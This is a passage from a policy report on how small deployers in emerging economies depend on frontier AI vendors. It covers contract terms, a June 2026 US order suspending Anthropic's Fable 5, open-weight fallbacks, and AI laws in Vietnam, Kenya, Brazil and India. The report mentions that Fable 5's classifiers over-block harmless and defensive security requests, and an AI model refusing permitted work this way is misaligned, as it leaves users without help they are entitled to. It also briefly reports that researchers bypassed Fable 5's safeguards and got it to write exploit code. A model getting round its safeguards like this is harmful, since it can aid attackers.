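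Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that has made independent evaluation a binding condition. Some have paid for it voluntarily. The Inter-American Development Bank published the audit of the Brazilian hospital system, and the Gates Foundation paid for the randomised trial of Penda's tool. In May 2026, the foundation announced a $200 million partnership with Anthropic for health, education and economic programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that the partnership could tie many services to one vendor's model and the vendor's own tests, and they call for independent evaluation of what the partnership funds.

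Funding conditions would also miss the many products built without foundation money, such as a chatbot that a lender in Dhaka pays for out of its own revenue. Eticas would profit from mandatory audits, so funders should be free to choose other evaluators, preferably local ones.

**A regional institute under the African Union** is still a proposal. The Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and a 2025 declaration announced a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, talent and businesses. National institutes remain rare in Africa. The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* maps existing and planned institutes in eleven places, and Kenya is the only African country among them.

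A shared institute makes sense for testing models in languages such as Kiswahili, Hausa and Somali, which are each spoken in several countries. A vendor would also find it harder to ignore 55 states than one. But if one or two richer members owned the computers and set the scoring, the rest might be left to translate and annotate, as in the joint tests. The institute's founders could reduce that risk by letting smaller members lead tests and run models remotely.

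The nearest thing to such an institute is probably the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, lead the hub together, and Canadian and British public bodies fund it. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes courses, policy research and work with community groups on a register of AI harms to women and girls. This work could help evaluators decide what to test, but the hub doesn't yet appear to run a standing programme of model tests.

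Fifteen organisations launched the **Global South Network for Trustworthy AI** at the India summit in February 2026. They announced five projects: multilingual tests, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for public buyers, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI tools deliver what clinicians need. The last project is the most relevant to the message line.

By the end of May, the network had made a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and announced a report on AI safety in the Global South, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026). The network hopes to publish the report's first edition before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. This is a reasonable start for three months' work, but it consists of advocacy and plans rather than test results.

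The network's members are close to the people who use these products, but membership doesn't give them computers, guaranteed model access or permanent funding. Some also have ties to industry. The AI laboratory of Cognizant, an IT company, is a member, and the Global Center on AI Governance has worked with Google and Meta. These ties don't make the network's findings wrong, but it should disclose them whenever it evaluates a partner's product.

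At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including others in Africa, in China and through the UN. He urged them to coordinate and to focus on problems that need work across borders. Kiswahili medical tests would be a good candidate, since several countries could use the same questions and add their own clinics, drugs and emergency numbers.

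## What a small buyer can demand, and what happens when access is withdrawn

A small buyer can demand very little from a frontier developer. The standard contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek make no promise that answers will be safe, limit compensation to about a year's fees, and let the vendor stop the service when the law requires it. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and customers everywhere lost them for nearly nineteen days. A deployer's best protection is a replacement it has already tested in its users' language. An open-weight model can be a good replacement if the deployer can add the safeguards the model lacks.

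### What the standard contracts promise

Suppose the Kenyan message line spends $1,000 a month on a model. The model tells a woman with signs of pre-eclampsia to rest, and her family later sues. The non-profit wants the vendor to share the cost.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is", with no warranty that its answers are accurate or complete. Customers must judge for themselves whether the answers suit their purpose and whether a person should review them first. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The non-profit could therefore recover at most $12,000, or $3,000 if it had been a customer for only three months. It could recover nothing for lost income or the cost of a substitute service.

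OpenAI promises a little more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. The definition of documentation includes material OpenAI publishes, so a lawyer might argue that a system card counts. OpenAI's liability is again limited to 12 months' payments, but the limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A version dated January 2026 keeps the 12-month limit, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms.

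DeepSeek (2025) also provides its API "as is" and limits compensation to 12 months' fees. The table compares the terms for a customer in Kenya.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise about the service | None | It will match its documentation | None |
| Limit on compensation | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' fees |
| Lawsuits the vendor pays for | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
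| Lawsuits the customer pays for | Over its data or prohibited uses | Over its application, its data or the model's answers | Over breaches of the terms, the law or other people's rights |
| Notice of new terms | 30 days | 30 days for important changes | No fixed period |
| Disputes | Arbitration in San Francisco, California law | Arbitration, California law | Court in Hangzhou, Chinese law |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's indemnities, which are promises to pay for lawsuits against customers, cover claims that the model's output infringes a copyright or similar right. They don't cover claims by injured patients, so they don't help with the family's claim. Under OpenAI's agreement, if the family also sued OpenAI over the message line, the non-profit might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs, and the 12-month limit wouldn't apply.

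Providers' terms create a further difficulty for health services. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and leave customers to comply with medical law. The *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), a newer DeepSeek text apparently meant for the UK, are stricter. They say that answers to medical questions are not advice and that nobody should act on them. A helpline that tells women when to go to hospital could hardly comply with that.

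Under OpenAI's terms, a customer loses its protection against copyright claims over the model's answers if it disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features. This gives firms a financial reason to leave the filters on, although that reason is unrelated to patient safety.

Even a strong claim against a vendor would rarely be worth pursuing. Under OpenAI's agreement, the party that starts an arbitration pays the filing fees, and a lawyer who knows California law could easily cost more than $12,000. The woman's family never signed any of these contracts, so they may have rights under Kenyan law that the contracts can't remove.

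### Changes, retirement and supported countries

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. On November 23, 2026, for example, it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22. After that date, requests to the model fail. The company advises customers to test the replacement well in advance.

Sixty days' notice is short for a careful test in two languages. The message line's planned test has 550 messages per language, and running each five times would produce 2,750 replies per language. A nurse who scored 100 a day would need 28 working days for Kiswahili and another 28 for English. The notice period has only about 43 working days, and fewer over Christmas, so the non-profit would have to drop some repeats or start before the announcement. It can plan ahead to some extent because Anthropic publishes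 an earliest retirement date for each active model. For Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is a year after release.

The non-profit also buys through a cloud company. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google Cloud's two Claude services set their own model retirement dates. Anthropic emails customers who use its own API but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves.

OpenAI's main agreement has no fixed notice period for retiring a model. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who then has five business days to give 30 days' notice that they are leaving. Five business days is too little time to find out whether the service has become worse in Kiswahili. DeepSeek can change or end services and promises only to tell customers promptly if this may affect their rights.

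Most emerging economies are on the vendors' lists of supported countries. OpenAI's mid-2026 list includes Bangladesh and every African member of the United Nations, but not Venezuela, Syria or Cuba. OpenAI's restriction also covers customers who offer the service to people in unlisted countries, so a Colombian health company could lose its account by serving patients across the border in Venezuela. DeepSeek does not promise to keep its service available in any particular country.

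A buyer's ownership can matter as much as its location. In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its rules on firms controlled from unsupported regions such as China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says such companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. A Kenyan lender with a Chinese parent company should check whether it still qualifies before it builds anything.

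None of the three main agreements requires the vendor to tell customers when it discovers a safety problem in a model. If Anthropic learned that Fable 5.1 had started reassuring women in Kiswahili when they had danger signs, it might well warn the non-profit, but the main terms wouldn't oblige it to. The customer, by contrast, has to tell Anthropic promptly if somebody breaks into the customer's account.

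### What small and large buyers have obtained

Small customers normally accept the standard terms by clicking a button. They can't add conditions through their own purchase orders, because OpenAI's agreement makes such additions void. But an order form takes precedence over the standard agreement, and if both sides have signed it, most later changes to the terms don't affect it. A bank that spends enough to negotiate an order form could include its requirements there, but the non-profit, with its $12,000 a year, probably couldn't.

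A small buyer can still ask for a few things under the standard terms. OpenAI will send customers its latest independent security audit once a year on request. The audit covers OpenAI's security policies and controls, not how the model behaves with patients. Anthropic promises to destroy a customer's confidential information when asked, except for backups and anything the law requires it to keep. Its terms also bar it from training models on customers' content.

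The US government has obtained better terms, but mostly on legal matters. Under OpenAI's 2024 terms for federal agencies, later policy changes don't bind an agency unless it agrees to them. Anthropic allows agencies to follow only US federal law when they carry out their duties under its data-processing terms. But OpenAI's 2026 federal agreement has the same clause on updates as the public one, so even a very large buyer has not secured a promise that the service will stay the same.

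The US government got much more outside these contracts. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises it early access to the company's most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Anthropic also promises to notify officials quickly when it finds a significant way around its safeguards. A health ministry in Nairobi would find similar notices useful, but Anthropic made these commitments to the government that had just blocked its models.

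### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. It provided the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, named Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12 (12:21 a.m. Saturday in Nairobi), Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

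The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic repeated the tests on other models and found that many could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a family of Chinese open-weight models. If that is right, the order kept a Kenyan bank from using Fable 5 but did little to stop attackers from getting the same help from other models. But this account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. The company was also in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after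 it refused contract terms on military use.

On June 26, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's new security commitments.

Reports differ on the dates and length of the suspension, partly because some measure the order and others the outage. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records June 30 as the day the order ended, which agrees with Anthropic's account. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, gives July 1, when customers could use Fable 5 again. The order was in force for 18 days, and the outage lasted nearly 19. The Next Web's "roughly three weeks" is therefore closer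 than the two weeks given in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers who used Fable 5 through a cloud company may have waited longer, since on June 30 Anthropic promised them access only "as quickly as possible".

The practical damage was probably small. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been on sale for just over three days, too little time for many firms to depend on it. A firm that had stayed on Opus 4.8 would have noticed nothing. The greatest risk was to products that automatically adopt the newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig singles out this set-up in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Such a product could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and lost it on Friday without anyone at the firm making a decision.

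Foreign customers had no notice of the suspension and no way to appeal it. The Atlantic Council points out that African governments learned about the order from the news, although they had no part in the dispute. A different contract would not have helped much. Anthropic can cut off customers immediately if the law prohibits the service, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI's agreement and DeepSeek's newer text both exclude liability for delays and failures caused by government action.

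Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The Atlantic Council sees a precedent in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and some companies sold weaker versions of their products abroad. It worries that a future regime could likewise reserve full capability for Americans. When access returned in June, Fable 5 came back worldwide at once, but some US organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign partners did, which offers limited support for this worry.

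### Why a sudden switch is a safety problem

A firm that suddenly loses access to its model can often switch to another by changing a line of code. But it may have no evidence about how the replacement behaves on the firm's task, with its system prompt and in its users' language. In the national institutes' joint test, two models differed widely in Kiswahili, so good results with one model are weak evidence about another.

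If 1,000 women a year write to the message line with danger signs, about 52 would write during a nineteen-day outage like the one in June. A tested model that fails 1% of the time would probably give at most one of them a bad reply. An untested replacement might do just as well, or it might fail 10% of the time and give about five of them a bad reply. The non-profit wouldn't know which until it had run the test on the replacement.

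Switching the line off isn't obviously safer, because then none of the 52 would get an answer from it. The non-profit could reduce both risks by deciding in advance what each part of the line does in an outage. Messages that match its list of danger phrases would still go to a nurse. The replacement could answer simple questions, such as when clinics are open, and everyone else would get a fixed reply with the number of the nearest clinic. The service would be poor for a few weeks, but the staff would know its limits.

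Banks and clinics may also need permission to switch models. Greenberg Traurig advises firms to check validation procedures, promises to customers and sector rules before they move work to another model. If a regulator approved a lender's chatbot with a particular model, for instance, the lender might need a new approval for the substitute, and should ask the regulator about this before an outage.

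A firm can still have problems after it regains access to the original model. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. A software firm that had tested Fable 5 on June 11 therefore got a somewhat different product under the same name on July 1.

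### Staged release and who gets the strongest models

The June order came during a staged release, in which a developer gives its strongest cybersecurity model to selected partners first. The partners use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers have comparable tools. Anthropic calls its scheme Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after only a handful of organisations could use a model of this class.

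Anyone who needs the model for security work waits longer. Fable 5 has most of Mythos 5's general abilities, but its classifiers block many security questions, including some that defenders ask. If an engineer at a Kenyan mobile-money company asked Fable 5 to search the company's own code for weaknesses, the request would probably go to an older model, while an engineer at a Glasswing partner could use Mythos 5. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

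It is unclear how many of these partners are in emerging economies. On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to a copy of its home page in Robelk1's *Fable 5 is nothing besides expensive loops*. The copy doesn't name the countries, so India or Brazil may be among them. Gorsky observed that African governments, network operators and universities were still left out that month.

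Outsiders benefit when partners fix widely used software such as Linux. But a partner in California has no reason to examine a Kenyan payment system or a county's patient records system, so flaws there may remain until attackers get similar tools, which Gorsky expected to happen within a year.

Opening the programme to everyone would defeat its purpose, because each additional user is another way the model could reach criminals. A better compromise would be to admit a few national computer emergency teams, which could check important local systems on behalf of many organisations. Vendors could vet these teams much as they vet other partners, although US export rules might still restrict their access.

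### Several suppliers and joint purchasing

Using two suppliers protects a firm only if they are unlikely to fail together. Anthropic and OpenAI are both subject to US export controls, and a firm that buys both through the same cloud company can lose both if that company closes its account. Pairing a US model with a Chinese or downloaded one gives the firm better protection against a US order to cut off access. Local data centres offer limited protection because, as the Atlantic Council explains, US controls generally follow the technology and the company, so they can reach an American firm's servers in Nairobi.

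The main cost of a second supplier is testing. At the rate researchers in Rwanda paid their evaluators, having two people score one reply to each of 550 messages would cost about $10,100 per language, nearly as much as the message line spends on its model in a year. Testing only the 300 emergency messages would cost about $5,500. The standby model could also draft replies to a sample of real messages, without sending them, so that the nurses can learn what mistakes it makes.

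A second supplier gives a small customer a way out, but not much bargaining power. No vendor will rewrite its contract to keep $12,000 a year. If 200 health organisations bought together, they would bring $2.4 million and one set of requests. They could sensibly ask for:

- safety results in the languages they use
- notice of safety problems that could affect patients
- a warning when the vendor changes a filter or fallback model
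- six months, instead of two, to move to a new model

A vendor has good reason to refuse advance warning of some filter changes, since it may need to block an attack immediately, but it could still tell customers afterwards. The other requests would cost it some money but wouldn't weaken its security. No vendor could promise to ignore an export order.

Joint buyers would also save on testing, whatever the vendor agreed to. If 50 Kenyan organisations shared the $10,100 test, each would pay about $200. Each would still have to check its own system prompt, but they could all use the same Kiswahili test messages about newborns and bleeding.

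The Atlantic Council wants African governments to negotiate as a bloc, through the African Union or a regional body. It considers this the most urgent of its four options because new infrastructure takes years to build and a continental AI capacity could take five to ten. It does not compare these options with what firms can do by themselves. A start-up can test a second model in a few weeks, while a joint position of more than fifty governments might take years, and the Council names how slowly institutions move as the drawback. Governments are better placed to seek things no firm can obtain, such as advance notice of export orders or a grace period for hospitals.

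### What an open-weight model gives and what it lacks

A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the same version for as long as it has a computer that can run it. The developer can't change that copy's filters or switch it off. If the Chinese government stopped Alibaba from releasing new Qwen models, a clinic in Dhaka could keep using the one it had already tested.

The firm can use an open-weight model without owning the computer that runs it. Several hosting companies may offer the same model, so the non-profit could change its supplier without changing its model. Most of its old test results would still apply, but it should run a short check because hosts can add filters or use compressed versions that behave differently. The ability to change hosts makes an open-weight model particularly useful as a standby, even for a firm that prefers a closed model for daily use.

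A buyer with access to the parameters can also make repairs that an API customer can't. A university in Nairobi could apply something like Aziz and colleagues' correction for refusals in low-resource languages to a downloaded model and share the result with local firms.

DeepSeek's terms allow customers to use its answers to train other models. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models with its service. OpenAI does too, with a few exceptions, such as classifiers that the customer keeps to itself. A Kenyan group could therefore use DeepSeek to create Kiswahili training examples for its own model, but would need to be careful with the two US vendors.

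What comes with the download is the trained behaviour, without the protections that a vendor runs on its servers. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored lower on safety without the company's risk-control system. A non-profit that ran its own copy would have to fill these gaps:

| Task | What the non-profit would need |
| --- | --- |
| Filtering | A classifier that works on Kiswahili mixed with English |
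| Monitoring | Records of conversations and somebody to look for misuse and errors |
| Security | Staff who update the server and protect women's messages |
| Repairs | A way to learn about new weaknesses and to correct or replace the model |
| Continuity | A second computer and a reliable power supply |

Free classifiers such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard cover part of this work, but staff are harder to find. A firm with three engineers may maintain the server well for six months and then lose the one person who understands it.

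Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the Atlantic Council warns about content controls that reflect the Chinese state's interests and past allegations of hidden access in Chinese-built infrastructure. It sees a move to Chinese suppliers as a choice between two foreign dependencies. That is true of DeepSeek's API, which the company can change or withdraw much as Anthropic can its own, but less true of a downloaded copy, which keeps working even if the company or the Chinese government cuts off access. A downloaded copy may still have the content controls trained into it, which would matter more to a news service than to a maternal health line.

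A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to its safety in other languages. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, the Chinese model Qwen3.5-27B was far safer in translation than the American model Olmo-3.1-32B. A buyer should check results like these for each model it considers, then run its own test.

### The case for staying with one well-tested vendor

For many small deployers, depending on a large vendor is safer than becoming independent. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to break them. The company said it was setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new bypasses. No clinic or start-up could match that, although most of this effort went into preventing cyberattacks and wouldn't help catch bad advice about a newborn.

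The quality of the models may be a stronger reason. Small models that a clinic can run cheaply often do badly in African languages, as the Hausa medical test showed. A clinic that switched to one would accept a daily risk to its patients to avoid a rare outage. Larger open-weight models may do much better, but they need expensive hardware or a hosting company, and using a host brings back part of the dependence on an outside provider.

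The June outage affected two models in their first week and left Anthropic's older ones running, so it also doesn't show that imported models are generally unreliable. The next order could cover a model that thousands of hospitals use, but a deployer can lower its exposure by waiting a few months before adopting a new release, which would also give it time to run its own tests.

The right choice depends on what happens when the service stops. A bookshop's chatbot can go offline for three weeks without hurting anyone, so a second supplier would waste money. A national health line needs a tested standby and enough staff to run it. The Kenyan non-profit falls between the two. It could stay with its vendor, keep a hosted open-weight model ready, and switch to it for one quiet day every six months, with both nurses reading the replies.

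## What national strategies and laws require of vendors and deployers

Vietnam has had a general AI law in force since March 2026. Kenya and Brazil have only bills, and India relies on existing laws and voluntary pledges. Vietnam's law puts most duties on the firm that sells a product under its own name. This is often a local firm without access to the model's training data or the developer's full test results. A regulator would struggle to get this information from a developer with no office in the country.

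### Four countries compared

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law in December 2025. The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines a developer as whoever builds or trains a model and directly controls its methods, data or parameters. A provider puts an AI system on the market under its own name, even if somebody else built it, and a deployer uses a system in its work. A decree with detailed rules took effect on May 1, 2026, and a list of 46 high-risk systems took effect on August 15.

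Kenya's Senate gave a similar bill its first reading in April 2026. In February, the High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality, iAfrica reports. In October, the Senate's technology committee rejected the bill because it found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry, according to *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026). *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on December 4 that the committee wants legislation to wait for a national AI policy.

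Brazil's Senate unanimously approved an AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies did not hold its planned vote on May 27, 2026. By late August the vote had no new date, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act* explains that the government had to send a separate bill to create the oversight system because only the executive can propose new administrative bodies. If the Chamber makes significant changes to the main bill, it goes back to the Senate.

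India's government guidelines of November 2025 relied on existing laws instead of proposing a general AI act.

| | Vietnam | Kenya | Brazil | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Latest status | Law in force | Bill; committee advises against proceeding | Bill; pending in the Chamber in August 2026 | Existing laws and voluntary pledges |
| Response to dependence on foreign models | State support for Vietnamese-language models and computing | None in the bill's official digest | Large public investment in AI | Domestic computing, partly with foreign money and chips |
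| Who must test | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, under the bill | Nobody yet under a general AI law | Nobody under a general AI law |
| Who must disclose | Providers and deployers | Providers and deployers, under the bill | Nobody yet under a general AI law | Nobody under a general AI law |
| Developer with no local office | Must have a local contact if it is the provider of a high-risk system | The digest lists no duty to appoint a representative | No general AI rule in force | No general AI rule |
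| Who enforces | Ministry of Science and Technology, with other ministries | A new AI Commissioner, under the bill | Data protection authority and sector regulators | Existing regulators |
| Money for oversight | No sum in the law | No sum in the digest | About $7 million initially | About $2 million initially |

The sums for Brazil and India are the rough trust and safety allocations in Dias's brief on AI assurance. Brazil's $7 million is less than 0.2% of the R$23 billion ($4.1 billion) in government AI investment reported in The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. Vietnam's science ministry is also to set up a national AI development fund in 2026 or 2027, according to VietnamPlus. Vietnam's law directs the fund to infrastructure, research, companies and training, but doesn't name testing imported models as a priority.

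### The message line under Kenya's bill and Vietnam's list

Kenya's bill treats AI in healthcare, education, agriculture, finance and several other sectors as high-risk, so it would probably cover the maternal health line. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the non-profit would have to assess risks and effects on human rights before launch, keep datasets and documentation, and make the system's decisions traceable and explainable. It could assess the risks with a few hundred test messages and its two nurses. But it couldn't explain why the model told a woman with danger signs to rest, because it has never been able to inspect the model.

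If the non-profit launched without the assessment, it could face a fine of up to five million shillings (about $38,000 at 130 shillings to the dollar), and those responsible could go to prison for up to two years. Directors who knew of the offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. Failing to disclose required information, including measures against bias, carries a fine of up to one million shillings, up to six months in prison, or both. The non-profit can do the assessment, but it could be penalised for not disclosing information that only the vendor has.

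These fines would be negligible for a frontier developer. The larger is less than 0.01% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California's stricter duties apply. Ngugi also mentions fines based on a percentage of turnover, which would matter much more to a large vendor, but Parliament's digest doesn't include them.

Vietnam defines high risk much more narrowly. Of the 46 listed systems, 31 concern transport and only two concern healthcare, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The healthcare systems it describes are surgical robots and other machines that treat patients without medical staff confirming each relevant change. A text service that advises pregnant women would probably not be high-risk in Vietnam. Its operator would still have to tell women they are talking to an AI system and report serious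 incidents, but the service wouldn't need the formal check that high-risk systems must pass before launch.

Kenya's definition could burden a chatbot that only gives a clinic's opening hours, while Vietnam's leaves out medical advice that a woman may act on alone. A better test would be how much harm a wrong answer could cause, which can range from a wasted trip if the opening hours are wrong to a death if the advice about pre-eclampsia is wrong.

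### How a local firm acquires duties it can't meet alone

In another invented example, a lender in Hanoi builds a loan assistant on an imported model that it reaches through an API. The assistant scores applicants and approves small loans without a credit officer, which puts it on Vietnam's high-risk list. The lender is the provider because it offers the assistant under its own brand, even though a company in California trained the model.

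Before launch, the lender must show that the system meets the law's requirements. It must manage the quality of training, testing and operating data "within technical capacity" and keep technical records. The lender has its own repayment data, system prompt and test results but lacks the model's training data, and the vendor may never have measured how the model treats Vietnamese borrowers.

The lender can ask the vendor, but the rules give it little support. According to Lao Dong's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, the decree requires a provider of a high-risk system to tell the deployer about the system's purpose, safe operating conditions, known risks and controls. This would help a credit union that bought the finished assistant from the lender, but not the lender itself, which is the provider and would have to supply the information.

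The California company is only the developer. Under the law, developers are expected to deal with incidents and supply information during inspections, but the main testing and documentation duties fall on providers. According to index.vn, the decree applies risk classification to AI systems, and to models only when they are components of a particular system. The vendor's general-purpose model therefore doesn't need a classification until the lender or someone else builds a product with it.

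The lender then has to send the science ministry a file on the system's risks. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that the decree requires only information the provider can lawfully access and control. It generally doesn't require source code, model parameters or raw training data. This is fair to the lender, but it leaves the vendor's results out of the ministry's file. Requiring those results would not produce them, and the lender would have to give up the product, though it could dishonestly submit guesses instead.

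If the assistant causes harm even though the lender followed the rules, the lender must compensate the borrower first. It may then seek reimbursement from the developer, subject to any agreement between them. Because standard vendor contracts limit compensation to about a year's fees, the lender might recover only a small part of a large payment. The borrower benefits from having a local firm to claim against, but the developer, which is best placed to correct the model, has little financial reason to do so.

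The regulator's questions in this case have different natural respondents:

| What the regulator wants to know | Who can answer | What the lender can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What data trained the model? | Vendor | Ask, and record the reply |
| How did the model do in safety tests in Vietnamese? | Vendor, if it ran any | Test the finished assistant |
| Did a filter or fallback model change an answer? | Vendor | Keep whatever information the API returns |
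| Do ethnic minority applicants get worse decisions? | Lender | Compare its decisions and repayments |
| Can a rejected applicant reach a person? | Lender | Show the procedure and how often people use it |

The lender can answer more of these questions than one might expect of a deployer. A law can reasonably require the lender to test its product and examine its decisions. The vendor should have to supply the facts about the model and say plainly if it has not tested the model in a particular language.

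Deployers need the same cooperation to report incidents. In Vietnam, providers and deployers have 72 hours to report an urgent incident and five working days for other serious ones, with a follow-up within 15 days. The lender can describe how the incident affected the borrower by these deadlines. But if a change to the vendor's filters caused the incident, the lender can explain it only if the vendor replies quickly.

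### Reaching a developer abroad

An October 2025 draft of Vietnam's AI law, published by VIBOnline (2025), covered foreign organisations whose AI activities affected Vietnam's market or users, wherever those activities took place. The final law is narrower and covers foreign organisations "participating in artificial intelligence activities in Viet Nam". A vendor could argue that answering requests on a server in Virginia is not an activity in Vietnam, though a regulator could reply that selling to a firm in Hanoi is.

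A February 2026 draft decree from Vietnam's science ministry would have required foreign providers to set up local operations. The prime minister signed the decree in April without that requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning local operations requirement in decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence*. The law still requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to name a legal contact in Vietnam. If their systems need mandatory certification, they must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative. Tilleke & Gibbins considers it unclear how these requirements apply to services from abroad. They probably wouldn't apply to the vendor behind the Hanoi lender's assistant, because the lender is the provider.

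A local representative gives the regulator a contact. To get information, the regulator also needs a rule specifying what the representative must produce and by when. Without one, the local office may simply forward the request to the company's headquarters in California.

Fines are hard to collect from a company with no assets in the country. In July 2026, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security proposed extending administrative penalties in all sectors to foreign firms without a local presence. Viet Nam News' *Penalties proposed for foreign nationals, entities without local presence* (2026) reports that the Finance Ministry asked whether officials could deliver penalty decisions to firms with no assets in Vietnam, or enforce them. The Ministry of Public Security replied that Vietnam would also need treaties with other countries.

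The trade ministry suggested blocking access to platforms and suspending transactions or accounts. The government can block an AI model without the vendor's consent, but much of the damage would fall on local customers. Viewers can switch from a blocked streaming service to another the same evening, whereas if Vietnam blocked a model's API, the clinics and lenders that use it would lose it overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June. Carrying out the threat may therefore do too much harm once many important services depend on a vendor.

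A vendor can also leave a small market if complying with its legal duties costs more than the sales are worth. A test costing roughly $10,000 per language is unlikely to drive away a company that sells to a whole country, but unlimited liability for every patient or borrower might.

*Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, an opinion piece in Kenya's The Standard, proposes that foreign providers carry out local impact assessments before they deploy systems trained on Kenyan data. The assessments are a good idea, but the condition would be hard to apply because a regulator can rarely establish what data a frontier model was trained on. It would also exempt models trained on no Kenyan data, which may be more likely to misunderstand Kenyan users. It would be simpler to require an assessment whenever a firm sells a system for a high-risk use in Kenya.

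Vietnam's approach has no track record yet. In May 2026, VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) found that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to certify high-risk systems. In June, Tilleke & Gibbins noted that the portal where firms should submit their risk files had not launched. Listed health, education and finance systems that were already running on August 15 have until September 2027 to comply. Systems that start within six months after August 15 have until March 2027, so a loan assistant launched in October has an earlier deadline than one launched in July.

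### Banks, medical products and public purchasing

A banking regulator can put strong pressure on a foreign vendor to provide information, without having to fine it, by acting through banks that need a licence from the regulator. It can tell a bank not to use a supplier that refuses to provide certain documents, and the vendor must then provide them or lose the bank's business.

The Reserve Bank of India took a similar approach to IT outsourcing in its 2023 directions, which left banks responsible for outsourced work and required audit rights in contracts with important suppliers. OpenAI's yearly security audit might meet part of such a requirement, but it doesn't show whether a model treats borrowers fairly, so a rule for AI would have to require evidence of that separately.

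Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* argues that the Central Bank of Kenya can already regulate technological change through its prudential guidelines, and that an AI Commissioner could duplicate this work. This is a good argument for banks, but a weaker one for the maternal health line, which no banking regulator supervises.

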